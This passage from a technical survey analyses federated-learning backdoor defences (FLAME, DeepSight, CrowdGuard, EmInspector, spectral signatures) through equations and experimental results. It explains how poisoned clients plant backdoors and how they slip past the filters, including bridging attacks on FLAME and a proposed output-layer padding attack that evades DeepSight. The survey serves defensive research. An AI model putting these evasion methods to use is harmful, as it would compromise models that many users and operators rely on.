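| Clients kept | honest client 1 and both sybils | all three honest clients |
| Average of the kept updates | (0.73, −0.53, 0) | (0.97, 0.09, 0.09) |
| Plain average of all five | (0.44, −0.12, 0.2) | (0.58, 0.26, 0.26) |

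FLAME solves Example B completely, but in Example A it does worse than plain averaging with no defence, moving the second coordinate backwards more than four times as far. Clipping has no effect in Example A, and FLAME's noise would be far too small to hide the shift.

Two of the five clients in Example A are sybils, which is within FLAME's stated limit. For the filter to work, though, the honest clients must not only be a majority but also link to each other at a shorter distance than the attackers need to link to a few of them. Nguyen and colleagues, however, write that FLAME makes no specific assumptions about how data is distributed among clients.

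### Whole models or updates

In the algorithm as printed, the server computes cosine distances between the clients' whole models, whereas the accompanying text describes angles between updates. The two can give different results. The global model w is usually much longer than any client's update, so whole models all point in nearly the same direction. The cosine distance between two of them is approximately

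‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² / (2‖w‖²)

ignoring the parts of the updates that run parallel to w. The printed version therefore measures how far apart the updates are, which depends on their lengths as well as their directions.

Suppose the model in Example A has a fourth parameter, which equals 10 and which no client changes, while the other three start at 0. As long as all the updates have length 1, the filter keeps the same three clients whether it compares updates or whole models. If the sybils triple their updates, the angles between updates stay the same, so a filter that compares updates still keeps both sybils and honest client 1. But the cosine distance between the whole models of any two honest clients is about 0.010, while the nearest sybil is 0.030 from honest client 1, so a filter that compares whole models keeps the three honest clients.

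Nguyen and colleagues list as an advantage of cosine distance that it doesn't change when an update is scaled up. This is true when comparing updates, but when comparing whole models, scaling up an update makes an attacker easier to catch. However, comparing whole models also makes an honest client look more like an outlier if it trains for more steps and so sends a longer update, and it lets an attacker move closer to the other clients by shrinking its update.

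The vector may also contain numbers that are not trained weights. *TL;DR:在实现FLAME的聚类时包含了BN统计量*, a bug report on an unofficial implementation, reports that the code includes batch-normalisation statistics, which are running averages computed from each client's data as it passes through the network. These can differ widely between honest clients, so anyone testing FLAME should check which vector the code compares.

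### Clipping to the median length

After filtering, the server clips the updates it has kept. The bound S is the median length of all n updates, including the rejected ones:

S = median(‖Δ₁‖, …, ‖Δₙ‖)

Nguyen and colleagues include the rejected updates when they compute the median length, which sets the clipping bound, in case the filter has removed honest clients. As long as most clients are honest, the median falls between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates, though attackers can still move it within that range. If 40 of 100 clients are attackers, they can lower the bound to about the length of the tenth shortest of the 60 honest updates by sending only very short updates, or raise it to about that of the tenth longest by sending only very long ones.

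A clipping bound that adapts each round is useful because honest updates get shorter during training. On network traffic from household devices, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. With a fixed bound of 10, the attack success rate was 100% once at least 35% of the attackers' training data was poisoned. Using the median update length as the bound kept the attack success rate at 0% and main-task accuracy high.

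### Adding noise

The server aggregates the clipped updates with equal weights and then adds an independent random number to every parameter:

w_new = w + (1/L) Σᵢ Δᵢ + N(0, σ²)

Here L is the number of clients kept, and N(0, σ²) is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise is proportional to the clipping bound:

σ = λS, where λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

This formula comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any one record can influence the output of a computation. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set R of possible outputs,

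Pr[M(D₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ R] + δ

For small ε and δ, someone who sees the output can hardly tell which dataset produced it. The noise needed depends on the sensitivity, the largest change that swapping one record can cause in the result.

### From privacy to "backdoor-free"

Nguyen and colleagues present a theorem that a model with this much noise is "backdoor-free". They take D₁ to be clean data and D₂ to be the same data with the backdoor. They argue that if the procedure is almost as likely to produce a given model from either dataset, the poisoned data can't have introduced a backdoor.

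The argument works only if ε is small. The definition also covers a change of only one record, whereas an attacker poisons many. The guarantee extends to larger changes but weakens as the number of changed records grows. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019), which found that differentially private, centralised training kept the attack success rate below 0.5% in every case tested. However, this is an experimental result rather than a proof, and it comes from applying privacy during training, whereas a FLAME server adds noise only after the clients have finished training.

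To carry the argument over to federated learning, Nguyen and colleagues observe that adding noise to every client's model and then averaging is equivalent to adding a smaller amount of noise to the average. If dᵢ is the sensitivity of client i's model, the variance of that noise is proportional to (1/n²) Σᵢ dᵢ². The server can't compute the dᵢ because it doesn't have the data, so they substitute the clipping bound:

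(1/n²) Σᵢ dᵢ² ≈ S²

Nguyen and colleagues support this substitution with a hypothesis that sensitivity increases with the size of the model's weights. The substitution is a poor approximation. If every dᵢ equals S, the left side is S²/n, so with 100 clients the two sides differ by a factor of 100. But the error leads to more noise, not less. Two clipped updates can differ by at most 2S, so the left side is at most 4S²/n, which is no larger than S² when there are four or more clients. The substitution could therefore be defended as an upper bound for a given S, though they don't give that reason.

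The second theorem is that backdoored models with an unusual direction or large weights have high sensitivity, so filtering them out or clipping them should reduce the noise needed. The proof covers only linear models, whose output w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ depends on the length of the weights and their angle θ to the input. For deep networks, which FLAME is meant to protect, Nguyen and colleagues rely on experiments and describe a proof as an open problem even for centralised training.

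### The privacy parameter behind the noise

The values of ε in the experiments are too large for the guarantee to mean anything.

| Task | λ | ε | Parameters in the model | Length of the noise vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 0.001 | 3,705 | 2.7 million | 1.6 S |
| Word prediction (Reddit) | 0.001 | 4,191 | 20 million | 4.5 S |
| Intrusion detection (device traffic) | 0.01 | 395 | 507,000 | 7.1 S |

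The last column is the typical length √p · λS of the noise over all p parameters. With ε = 1, the definition allows an outcome to be about 2.7 times as likely on one dataset as on the other. With ε = 3,705, the factor is about 10^1609. An outcome with a chance of one in 10^1600 on clean data could be certain on poisoned data without breaking the guarantee.

The noise doesn't achieve these values. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that the classical noise formula, which FLAME uses, fails to provide (ε, δ)-privacy when ε is large. If the sensitivity is S, noise of 0.001 S corresponds to an ε of about 500,000 for a comparable δ.

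Differential privacy can give a guarantee against backdoors, but only under much stricter conditions than FLAME's. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives one for centralised training, assuming limits on how many training examples the attacker can change and how far the trigger can alter the test input. It certifies a randomised procedure's majority prediction for individual inputs, and only where the leading class is far enough ahead of the runner-up. Estimating the certificate involves training many models. FLAME's server produces one model, and its attacker may control nearly half the clients and use any trigger.

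The practical effect of FLAME's noise is harder to determine. Suppose attackers make up 5% of the clients that pass the filter, and all push in the same direction with updates of length S. They move the average by 0.05 S in that direction. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.001 S in the image and word tasks, so it can't hide a push fifty times as large. Over millions of parameters, however, the random changes add up to a vector longer than a typical update, and they may damage a backdoor more than they damage the main task, though this has to be tested by experiment. Nguyen and colleagues found that raising λ lowers both the attack success rate and main-task accuracy. They say the server can determine the privacy budget empirically, although the theory was meant to avoid extensive tuning.

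### Is the noise needed after filtering?

Nguyen and colleagues tested how the steps work together on the device traffic, with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by main-task accuracy.

| σ | Noise only | Filter and noise | Filter, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
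| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone stopped the backdoor only at a level that nearly halved accuracy. With the filter, the smallest amount tested was enough. But the table has no row for σ = 0, so it doesn't show whether the filter needed noise. In another test with the same number of attackers on the same kind of data, the filter caught every poisoned model. The table also doesn't show that clipping reduces the noise required, because the filter without clipping already cut the attack success rate to 0% at σ = 0.01. Adding clipping raised accuracy at that noise level from 80.5% to 100%.

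A simpler combination of filtering, clipping and noise did much worse than FLAME on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With k-means as the filter, a fixed clipping bound of 1 and fixed noise of 0.01, the attack success rate was 51.9% and accuracy was 60.24%, compared with 0% and 89.87% for FLAME.

### Results against published attacks

The main experiments used several backdoor attacks from earlier work, including distributed backdoors. In constrain-and-scale, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker trains its model to stay close to honest ones and then scales the update. The edge-case attack uses inputs that honest clients rarely have. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack repeatedly pulls the poisoned model back within a set distance of the global model.

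| Attack | Dataset | Attack success, no defence → FLAME | Main-task accuracy, no defence → FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Reddit | 100% → 0% | 22.6% → 22.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale | CIFAR-10 | 81.9% → 0% | 89.8% → 91.9% |
| Constrain-and-scale | Device traffic | 100% → 0% | 100% → 99.8% |
| Distributed backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% → 3.2% | 57.4% → 76.2% |
| Edge-case | CIFAR-10 | 42.8% → 4.0% | 84.3% → 79.3% |
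| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.1% → 0.5% | 68.8% → 65.1% |
| Untargeted | CIFAR-10 | – | 46.7% → 91.3% |

Accuracy on Reddit is low because predicting the next word is difficult, and the same model reached only 22.7% even without an attack. FLAME stopped or nearly stopped every attack in the table, and no other defense in the same paper did as well on all three datasets under constrain-and-scale. Accuracy fell only slightly under that attack, but it fell by 5.0 percentage points under the edge-case attack and 3.7 under PGD.

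The figures for the filter alone are easy to misread because Nguyen and colleagues define the "true positive rate" as the share of rejected models that were poisoned. Most researchers call this precision, and use "true positive rate" for the share of poisoned models that a filter rejects. Nguyen and colleagues also define the "true negative rate" as the share of accepted models that were honest.

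| Dataset | Share of rejected models that were poisoned | Share of accepted models that were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 22.2% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 86.2% |
| Device traffic | 59.5% | 100% |

On Reddit, the filter caught all the attackers but rejected seven honest clients for every two attackers, so 22.2% of the rejected clients were attackers. Under the usual definition, 22.2% would mean that the filter missed most attackers. On CIFAR-10, it rejected about three honest clients for each attacker and still let some attackers through. A rule that keeps only the tightest majority can be expected to reject many honest clients. These rejections barely affected accuracy here, but they matter more when the rejected clients hold data that no other client has.

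Nguyen and colleagues tested such a case by giving each CIFAR-10 client a growing share of images from a single class. When the clients' data differed strongly, the filter no longer detected the poisoned models, yet the attack success rate stayed at 0%. Accuracy was 91.9% when 60% of each client's images came from one class and 91.0% when all of them did. These results come from a round near the end of training, when the model had already learned from the kinds of clients that FLAME was now rejecting. FLAME failed in the longer training runs covered in the section on spectral filtering.

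### When half the clients are malicious

FLAME worked in these tests as long as the malicious share was below 50%. At exactly 50%, the filter accepted every model. The clustering rule explains why. With 50 honest and 50 malicious clients in two separate groups, neither has the required 51, so the first group that is large enough is the one containing everyone. Above 50%, the attackers can form the majority themselves, and the attack succeeded. (For the 50% case, Nguyen and colleagues report a true positive rate of 0% and a true negative rate of 100%. These figures fit the usual definitions but not their own, under which the second would be 50%.)

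Below that threshold, the number of clients per round did not affect the attack success rate. It was 0% in every round when the server drew between 60 and 90 clients from a pool of 100 with 25 attackers.

### Attackers who try to blend in

Nguyen and colleagues also used the device traffic to test several ways of evading the filter. When they divided 40 attackers among up to eight backdoors, the filter still rejected all 40, along with two honest clients. Adding noise to disguise the poisoned models also failed.

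The most revealing test is model alignment, in which each of 80 attackers among 200 clients poisoned a random proportion of its data, between 5% and 20%. Attackers who all poison the same proportion produce similar models, with a gap between them and the honest ones. Varying the proportion fills this gap, because the least poisoned models form a bridge from the honest clients to the most poisoned ones. HDBSCAN's core distance can guard against such bridges, but FLAME disables it by setting k = 1.

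| | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy | "True positive rate" | "True negative rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 100% | 91.98% | 0% | 33.04% |
| All of FLAME | 0% | 100% | 5.68% | 33.33% |

Against this attack, the filter alone rejected none of the 80 attackers and kept only about 40 honest clients. This raised the malicious share from 40% before filtering to about 67% after it.

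The full method reduced the attack success rate to 0%, even though about two thirds of the accepted models were still poisoned. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an attacker who stays close to the honest models has less impact, which the noise then averages out. But the test doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of clipping. Accuracy also rose from 91.98% to 100%, which noise alone would be unlikely to cause, so clipping may explain much of the result. Against such an attacker, FLAME's protection depends on clipping and noise, and on how well they are tuned.

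### Disputes over copies of FLAME

FLAME's steps depend on each other, so testing the filter alone doesn't test FLAME. Nguyen and colleagues report that one group claimed to have bypassed FLAME with a distributed backdoor but had left out clipping and noise, and that the group later corrected the claim. In an extended version of their paper, they also reject the claims of later attack papers, including 3DFed, arguing that these papers misapplied FLAME and reported their results selectively. Nguyen and colleagues are defending their own work, and the dispute is hard to settle without running the same code.

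An unofficial implementation of FLAME on GitHub gives some outside support for the method. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a simple trigger attack from 70.2% to 3.33% when clients had similar data, and from 70.53% to 7.22% when their data differed. Main-task accuracy fell by about 1.6 percentage points in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

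## DeepSight: inferring a client's training data from its output layer

On the Reddit dataset, FLAME's filter rejected far more honest clients than attackers, because it rejects any update outside the main group, whether the cause is poisoning or unusual data. Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) designed DeepSight to distinguish these causes. It estimates from each update how varied the client's training labels were, and rejects groups of clients whose labels were suspiciously uniform.

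DeepSight's premise is that backdoor training data are more uniform than honest data. One of the test backdoors makes a text model suggest "delicious" after "pasta from astoria tastes". If the full sentence makes up half of a malicious client's training data, half of the labels come from five words in a vocabulary of 50,000. An honest user writes about many things, so the labels are more varied. A classifier's output layer has one neuron for each possible label. Training changes a neuron most when its label comes up often, so the update reveals roughly which labels the client trained on.

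An attacker could avoid detection by poisoning only a little of the data, but the backdoor is then weak, and the attacker has to scale up the update for the backdoor to have an effect. DeepSight therefore also clips updates, and Rieger and colleagues expect the filter to stop strong backdoors and clipping to stop weak ones. They assume that attackers control fewer than half the clients and know the server's algorithm and settings, but they don't require the server to have data of its own.

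### Energies, counts and prediction ratios

DeepSight's first measure is the energy of each output neuron, which is the total amount by which the client changed that neuron's parameters. For neuron i, with bias bᵢ and weights wᵢₕ from the previous layer,

Eᵢ = |Δbᵢ| + Σₕ |Δwᵢₕ|

where Δ is the difference between the client's model and the global model. The server then squares the energies and divides by their sum:

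Cᵢ = Eᵢ² / Σⱼ Eⱼ²

Rieger and colleagues call Cᵢ the normalised update energy (NEUP). Scaling the whole update by a factor λ multiplies both the numerator and denominator of Cᵢ by λ², so an attacker can't change its value that way.

The second measure counts how many output neurons changed substantially. For a model with P classes, the server sets the threshold

ξ = max(0.01, 1/P) · maxᵢ Cᵢ

and counts the neurons with Cᵢ > ξ. This count, which the paper calls "threshold exceedings", is high when a client trained on many different labels and low when a few labels dominated.

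The third measure compares predictions. The server has no real data, so it generates M = 20,000 random inputs xₘ and runs them through both the client's model wₖ and the global model w. For each class i, it averages the ratio of the two predicted probabilities:

Rᵢ = (1/M) Σₘ f(xₘ; wₖ)ᵢ / f(xₘ; w)ᵢ

The inputs needn't make sense, because training heavily on one label raises that label's probability for almost any input. Suppose the global model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, while the client's model gives one class 0.55 and the others 0.05 each. The ratios, which the paper calls "division differences" or DDifs, are 5.5 for that one class and 0.5 for the rest. Unlike the energies, DDifs change when an attacker scales the update, because the scaled model makes different predictions.

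### A ten-class example

For example, two clients might train a ten-class model. One has an even mix of labels and changes all ten output neurons equally, while the other has trained mostly on one label.

| | Even mix | One dominant label |
|---|---|---|
| Energies | all equal | 10 for one neuron, 0.5 for each of the other nine |
| Normalised energies | 0.1 each | about 0.98 and 0.002 |
| Threshold (a tenth of the largest) | 0.01 | about 0.098 |
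| Neurons above the threshold | 10 | 1 |

Because the server squares the energies, a neuron counts in a ten-class model only if its energy is more than about 32% of the largest one. With 100 or more classes, the cutoff is 10%. For ten classes, the formula and the main text both give a factor of one tenth, but an appendix to the paper describes the factor as 1% "but at most 1/P", which would make it 1%.

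The server labels a client suspect if its count is below half the median count for the round. If most clients in the example have a count of 10, the boundary is 5, and the client with the dominant label falls below it.

The rule can fail when there are few classes. The neuron with the largest energy always exceeds the threshold, so every count is at least 1. In a model with two classes, the median count is at most 2 and the boundary at most 1, so no client's count can fall below it. The paper's text flags only counts below the boundary, but its pseudocode also flags counts equal to it, which would make detection possible. Anyone using DeepSight for a yes-or-no task such as fraud detection should check which version the code follows.

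### From labels to a decision

A suspect label alone doesn't exclude a client. The server groups clients that seem to have trained on similar data and decides on each group as a whole:

1. It runs HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME uses, five times: once on the cosine distances between clients, once on their normalised energies, and three times on the prediction ratios, with new random inputs each time.
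2. For each clustering, it gives two clients a distance of 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if not. It averages the three distances based on prediction ratios, then averages the result with the other two distances.
3. It runs HDBSCAN once more on these combined distances to get the final clusters.
4. It rejects a whole cluster if at least a third of its members have suspect labels.
5. It clips the remaining updates to the median length of all updates, as FLAME does, and averages them.

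Two clients that share a cluster by cosine distance, by energy and in one of the three ratio clusterings have a combined distance of (0 + 0 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.22. They will probably end up in the same final cluster even though two of the ratio clusterings separate them. An attacker who wants to join an honest cluster therefore has to resemble its members on several measures at once.

Deciding by cluster can correct labelling mistakes in both directions. DeepSight keeps an honest client with a low count if most clients in its cluster have normal counts, and it rejects a poisoned model that was not flagged if enough of the others in its cluster were. Rieger and colleagues set the limit at a third rather than a half because the labels miss poisoned models more often than they flag honest ones. DeepSight can also accept every client, whereas FLAME rejects some in nearly every round.

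The cosine distance compares only the biases of the output layer, so in a ten-class model it uses ten numbers per client. The pseudocode does not specify a minimum cluster size or how to handle clients that HDBSCAN leaves outside every cluster. The hdbscan library labels all such outliers −1, so code that only compares labels would treat unrelated outliers as one cluster.

In the final round, the server also averages each cluster separately, including the rejected ones, and sends each client the model for its own cluster instead of a single shared model. This keeps a surviving backdoor away from honest clients as long as the clusters are correct, but it doesn't suit an operator who wants one model to release.

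### Main results

Rieger and colleagues compared DeepSight with other defences under the constrain-and-scale attack. In the Reddit experiment, 10 of 100 clients were malicious. In the experiment on traffic from a smart weather station, 25 of 100 were malicious, and half of those clients' training data was poisoned. "Precision" in the table is the share of rejected clients that were malicious. The paper lists FLAME under its earlier name, FLGuard.

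| Defence | Reddit: attack success | Reddit: accuracy | Reddit: precision | Traffic: attack success | Traffic: accuracy | Traffic: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.4% | – | 100% | 100% | – |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 22.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 32.7% |
| FLAME | 0% | 21.7% | 20.4% | 0% | 100% | 59.5% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 22.6% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

DeepSight rejected all the attackers and no honest clients in both tests. FoolsGold failed on the weather station. Rieger and colleagues attribute this to honest clients having similar data, the problem in Example B. FLAME also stopped both attacks, so DeepSight's advantage here is that it keeps more honest clients, which raised accuracy on Reddit by 0.9 percentage points.

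Results for 24 types of household device were less consistent. Average attack success fell from 85.8% to 0% and average accuracy from 97.2% to 96.5%, but accuracy on one smart light bulb fell from 100% to 83.7%. For a sensor gateway, the filter rejected no models, and clipping alone kept attack success at 0%. Most of the poisoned models there had counts just above the boundary of 29, while honest ones averaged 57. For three devices, including the weather station, the attack failed even without a defence, although the main comparison gives an undefended attack success rate of 100% for the weather station.

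In the image experiments, with 20 malicious clients among 100, DeepSight reduced attack success from 96.3% to 0.3% on MNIST and from 100% to 0% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the filter separated malicious from honest clients perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the paper gives no precision and reports that 80% of the accepted clients were honest, the same share as before filtering. The filter had rejected no clients, so the CIFAR-10 result is evidence for clipping rather than for inspecting output layers.

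Without an attack, DeepSight slowed early training slightly and then nearly matched plain averaging, while Krum stalled at about 60% accuracy. Filtering and aggregation took 1.15 minutes for 100 small traffic models and 6.02 minutes for 100 Reddit models with 20 million parameters each. Computing the prediction ratios took 5.7 of the 6.02 minutes, but the server can do this in parallel.

### What the filter and clipping each contribute

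Rieger and colleagues tested the filter and clipping separately on nine device types. The attackers tried to hide between one and thirteen kinds of traffic from the Mirai malware, with 65% of their training data poisoned. Hiding more kinds makes the poisoned data more varied. The table gives attack success rates.

| Kinds of attack traffic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
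| Clipping only | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Filter only | 0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

This is the best evidence for the design. The filter stopped the simple backdoor, which clipping did not, but it did almost nothing against a backdoor covering thirteen kinds of traffic, where clipping worked much better. With three kinds, attack success was 31.2% with clipping alone, 41.5% with the filter alone and 0.6% with both.

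Whether the filter needs all its parts is less clear. Another experiment measured the share of poisoned models that each part caught by itself. These are some of the harder cases:

| Test | Cosine clusters | Ratio clusters | Energy clusters | Suspect labels | DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart plug, 10% of data poisoned | 0% | 100% | 100% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Camera, 10% of data poisoned | 16.7% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
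| Weather station, attacker imitates honest ratios | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weather station, three backdoors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Reddit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clustering by energy alone caught every poisoned model in all 20 tests, as did the complete filter, so the experiment doesn't show that combining the measures improves detection. The combination may still protect honest clients, because each clustering rejects outliers when used alone, but the results don't include how many honest clients each part rejected. On Reddit, clustering by prediction ratios kept the poisoned models, which were so alike that the algorithm treated them as the main group.

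### The designers' own attacks

In several other tests, the attacker knew about the defence. Rieger and colleagues trained poisoned models to imitate the prediction ratios of honest ones, and even gave the attacker the honest models to copy. This defeated the ratio-based clustering but not the rest of the filter. Adding random noise at 36 strengths also failed. A distributed backdoor on Reddit had a success rate of 64.5% without a defence and 0% with DeepSight.

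DeepSight reduced main-task accuracy more when defending against the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, from 86.46% to 80.54%. It cut the attack's success rate from 53.06% to 7.14%, below the 11.2% that the model's ordinary mistakes produce without an attack.

Mixing clean data into the poisoned data weakens the filter, as the premise implies. The filter missed 6 of 25 attackers when 8% or 10% of their data was poisoned, and all 25 when 5% was. The attack still failed each time because the backdoor was too weak to survive clipping and averaging. Against a bridging attack like the one that got all 80 attackers past FLAME's filter, DeepSight rejected 61 of 80 attackers and no honest clients.

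An attacker can also avoid leaving evidence in the output layer by not training it. Rieger and colleagues tried this on device traffic, with 90% of the data poisoned and up to 100,000 passes over it, and couldn't get the backdoor into even the attacker's own model. It could still work on other models, since the attack on image encoders described below works entirely through the earlier layers. If the output layer doesn't change, its energies are all 0 and the normalised energy is 0/0, so the code needs a rule for this case.

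DeepSight's designers ran all of these tests. *Venomancer* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a backdoor attack that gets past DeepSight. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, still includes DeepSight among the defences it tests.

### Padding the output layer

The algebra suggests a more direct attack, which Rieger and colleagues do not report testing. Classifiers usually turn their output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. If an attacker adds the same vector c to the weights of every output neuron, the energies change, but all the scores shift equally, so the predictions stay the same.

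Suppose the absolute values in c add up to 10 for the client with one dominant label in the ten-class example. The energies of the other nine neurons rise from 0.5 to between 9.5 and 10.5, while the dominant neuron's energy is at most 20. Each of the nine then has a normalised energy of at least (9.5/20)², or about 23%, of the largest, which is above the 10% threshold. The client's count rises from 1 to at least 9, so it no longer looks suspect.

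The attackers may still end up in a separate cluster, but DeepSight accepts any cluster with too few updates labelled suspect. Clipping is then the only remaining defense, and it let through 87.5% of attacks with the simple backdoor. The padding makes the update longer, so clipping would shrink the backdoor somewhat more. Only an experiment can show how much of the backdoor would survive. The server could block this version of the attack by subtracting the average change across all output neurons before it computes the energies. An attacker might then pad weights attached to hidden neurons that are almost always inactive.

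### Honest clients that hold one class

The client with one dominant label could be an honest client that holds photographs of only one class. If most other clients have mixed data, the server labels it suspect, and the clustering is unlikely to help, because it groups the client with others that trained on the same few labels. DeepSight would then reject an honest client of the kind it was designed to keep.

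Rieger and colleagues tested a different case, in which every client held a single class. All the counts are then close to 1, so the boundary is about 0.5 and no client can fall below it. With 20 attackers among 100 clients on CIFAR-10, the filter rejected no clients. Clipping again reduced attack success from 100% to 0%, with an accuracy of 91.9%. This test shows that DeepSight does no harm when all clients have single-class data, but it did not cover a few such clients among many with mixed data.

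If we treat each of the three coordinates as the only weight of one output neuron, DeepSight accepts every client in Examples A and B, and the result is the plain average. The honest clients all have a count of 1, as do both attackers in Example B. The sybils in Example A have a count of 2 because they change two coordinates, so their data seems more varied than the honest clients' data. The boundary is 0.5 in both examples, and every count is above it.

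### Models without a classification layer

DeepSight needs an output neuron for each class. Some federated systems instead train an encoder on unlabelled images. The encoder turns each image into a representation, a vector of several hundred numbers, and someone later trains a classifier on these representations. The encoder's last layer has no neurons that stand for labels, so DeepSight can't infer anything about the mix of labels from the energies or the counts.

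Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmInspector*, showed that such encoders are easy to backdoor. Each malicious client trains its encoder to give any image with the trigger nearly the same representation as a reference picture of the target class, such as a truck. It also trains the encoder to leave the representations of clean images unchanged. Any classifier later built on the encoder inherits the backdoor. When 20% of clients were malicious, the attack had a success rate of 96.89% on CIFAR-10.

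Their defence, also called EmInspector, looks for encoders that agree too well with the others. The server runs an inspection image x through every client's encoder f and adds up each client's similarities to the rest:

dᵢ(x) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos( f(x; wᵢ), f(x; wⱼ) )

A client gains a point if its total is at or above both the mean and the median for that image, and loses a point otherwise. After scoring the clients on all the images, the server rejects every client with a positive score. Like FoolsGold, EmInspector relies on attackers with a shared goal being similar, but it compares how the clients' models process an image rather than the updates themselves.

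The main tests used 100 unlabelled inspection images and 25 clients, 10 of which the server picked each round. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% with FoolsGold, 99.40% with FLAME and 17.71% with EmInspector, compared with 13.03% without an attack. Qian and colleagues describe DeepSight but did not include it in the comparison. Ten inspection images were enough on CIFAR-10, and street-sign photographs from an unrelated dataset also worked.

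EmInspector caught every attacker in its detection tests, but it rejected more honest clients when fewer clients were malicious. It rejected 35% of honest clients when there were no attackers, 20% when attackers made up 10% of clients, and 5% when they made up 20%. This happens because it compares clients with the average, and some will always be above it. Without an attack, the filtering lowered accuracy only slightly, from 71.06% to 70.64%, though the experiment doesn't show whose data the model lost.

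Qian and colleagues also gave each attacker its own reference picture or its own clean model to imitate, and EmInspector still worked. Neither change makes the attackers aim for a lower similarity score. Attackers that also trained for that goal would be a harder test.

### Asking the clients: CrowdGuard

DeepSight uses random inputs because the server has no data. The clients do have data, and some of DeepSight's designers used this in their next defence. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, point out that DeepSight's assumption breaks down when honest clients each hold a single class. Their alternative sends every client's model to the other clients for inspection:

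1. Each client runs its own data through all the models and records the output of every layer, including the hidden ones.
2. It measures how far each model's outputs have moved from those of the global model, by cosine distance and by ordinary distance, and divides the result by the same figure for its own model.
3. It applies statistical tests to these ratios. If they show a significant irregularity, it splits the models into two groups, marks the smaller one as malicious and repeats the tests on the rest.
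4. It sends the server a vote on every model.
5. The server divides the clients' votes into two clusters, discards the smaller cluster, and adopts the most common set of votes in the larger one.

The clients don't need examples of the trigger. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues argue that a backdoor changes some hidden layers even for clean inputs, and that the attacker can't adjust its model to data it has never seen. The last step protects against malicious clients that vote dishonestly, but only if honest clients are the majority.

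In the standard test, 20 clients, 9 of them malicious, trained on CIFAR-10 data with different main classes. CrowdGuard reduced attack success from 80% to 0% and identified every client correctly. It did equally well in almost all the other tests, including one in which ten clients each held a different class and four of them were attackers. The exception was the first round of training from a random model, when it accepted every client, although the backdoor had no effect at that stage. The comparison with other defences did not include DeepSight, so it does not directly measure CrowdGuard's improvement over DeepSight.

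CrowdGuard is much more demanding to run. Models can reveal information about their training data, so CrowdGuard inspects them inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. Checking 20 models this way took a client 29.5 seconds on average. Each client also has to receive every other client's model in each round. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues intend the system for small groups, such as a few hospitals or computing centres. For larger groups, they suggest using only some of the clients as inspectors, but attackers could then be a majority of the inspectors even if they are a minority of all clients.

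## Spectral filtering: finding outliers in the covariance of representations

CrowdGuard works because a backdoor changes a model's hidden layers. Spectral filters use statistics to look for the same change. They collect representations, the vectors of activations that inputs produce in a late hidden layer, and search for a direction along which a small group differs from the rest. Researchers first used this method to clean training sets they could inspect image by image. A federated server can't see the images, so it has to work with summaries from the clients.

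### Covariance and its top eigenvector

For n representations hᵢ with mean μ, the variance along a direction v (a vector of length 1) is the average of ((hᵢ − μ) · v)². The covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ

holds this information for every direction at once, since the variance along v equals vᵀCv. The top eigenvector of C is the direction with the largest variance, and its eigenvalue is that variance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the top few such directions.

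Suppose an attacker poisons a share ε of the points, which shifts the mean of the poisoned points by a vector Δ but leaves their covariance unchanged. The covariance of all the points is then the clean covariance plus ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. The added term increases the variance along Δ by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² and doesn't change the variance in perpendicular directions. If the increase is large enough, the top eigenvector turns towards Δ, and the poisoned points lie far out along it.

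Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, called this trace a spectral signature. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 after adding mislabelled images that carried a small mark, the trigger. Adding planes labelled as birds raised the largest singular value of the bird class's representations, which measures their spread in the direction where they vary most, from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding cars labelled as cats raised the cat class's value from 1,017 to 1,884. The signal was too weak to detect in the raw pixels. Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label.

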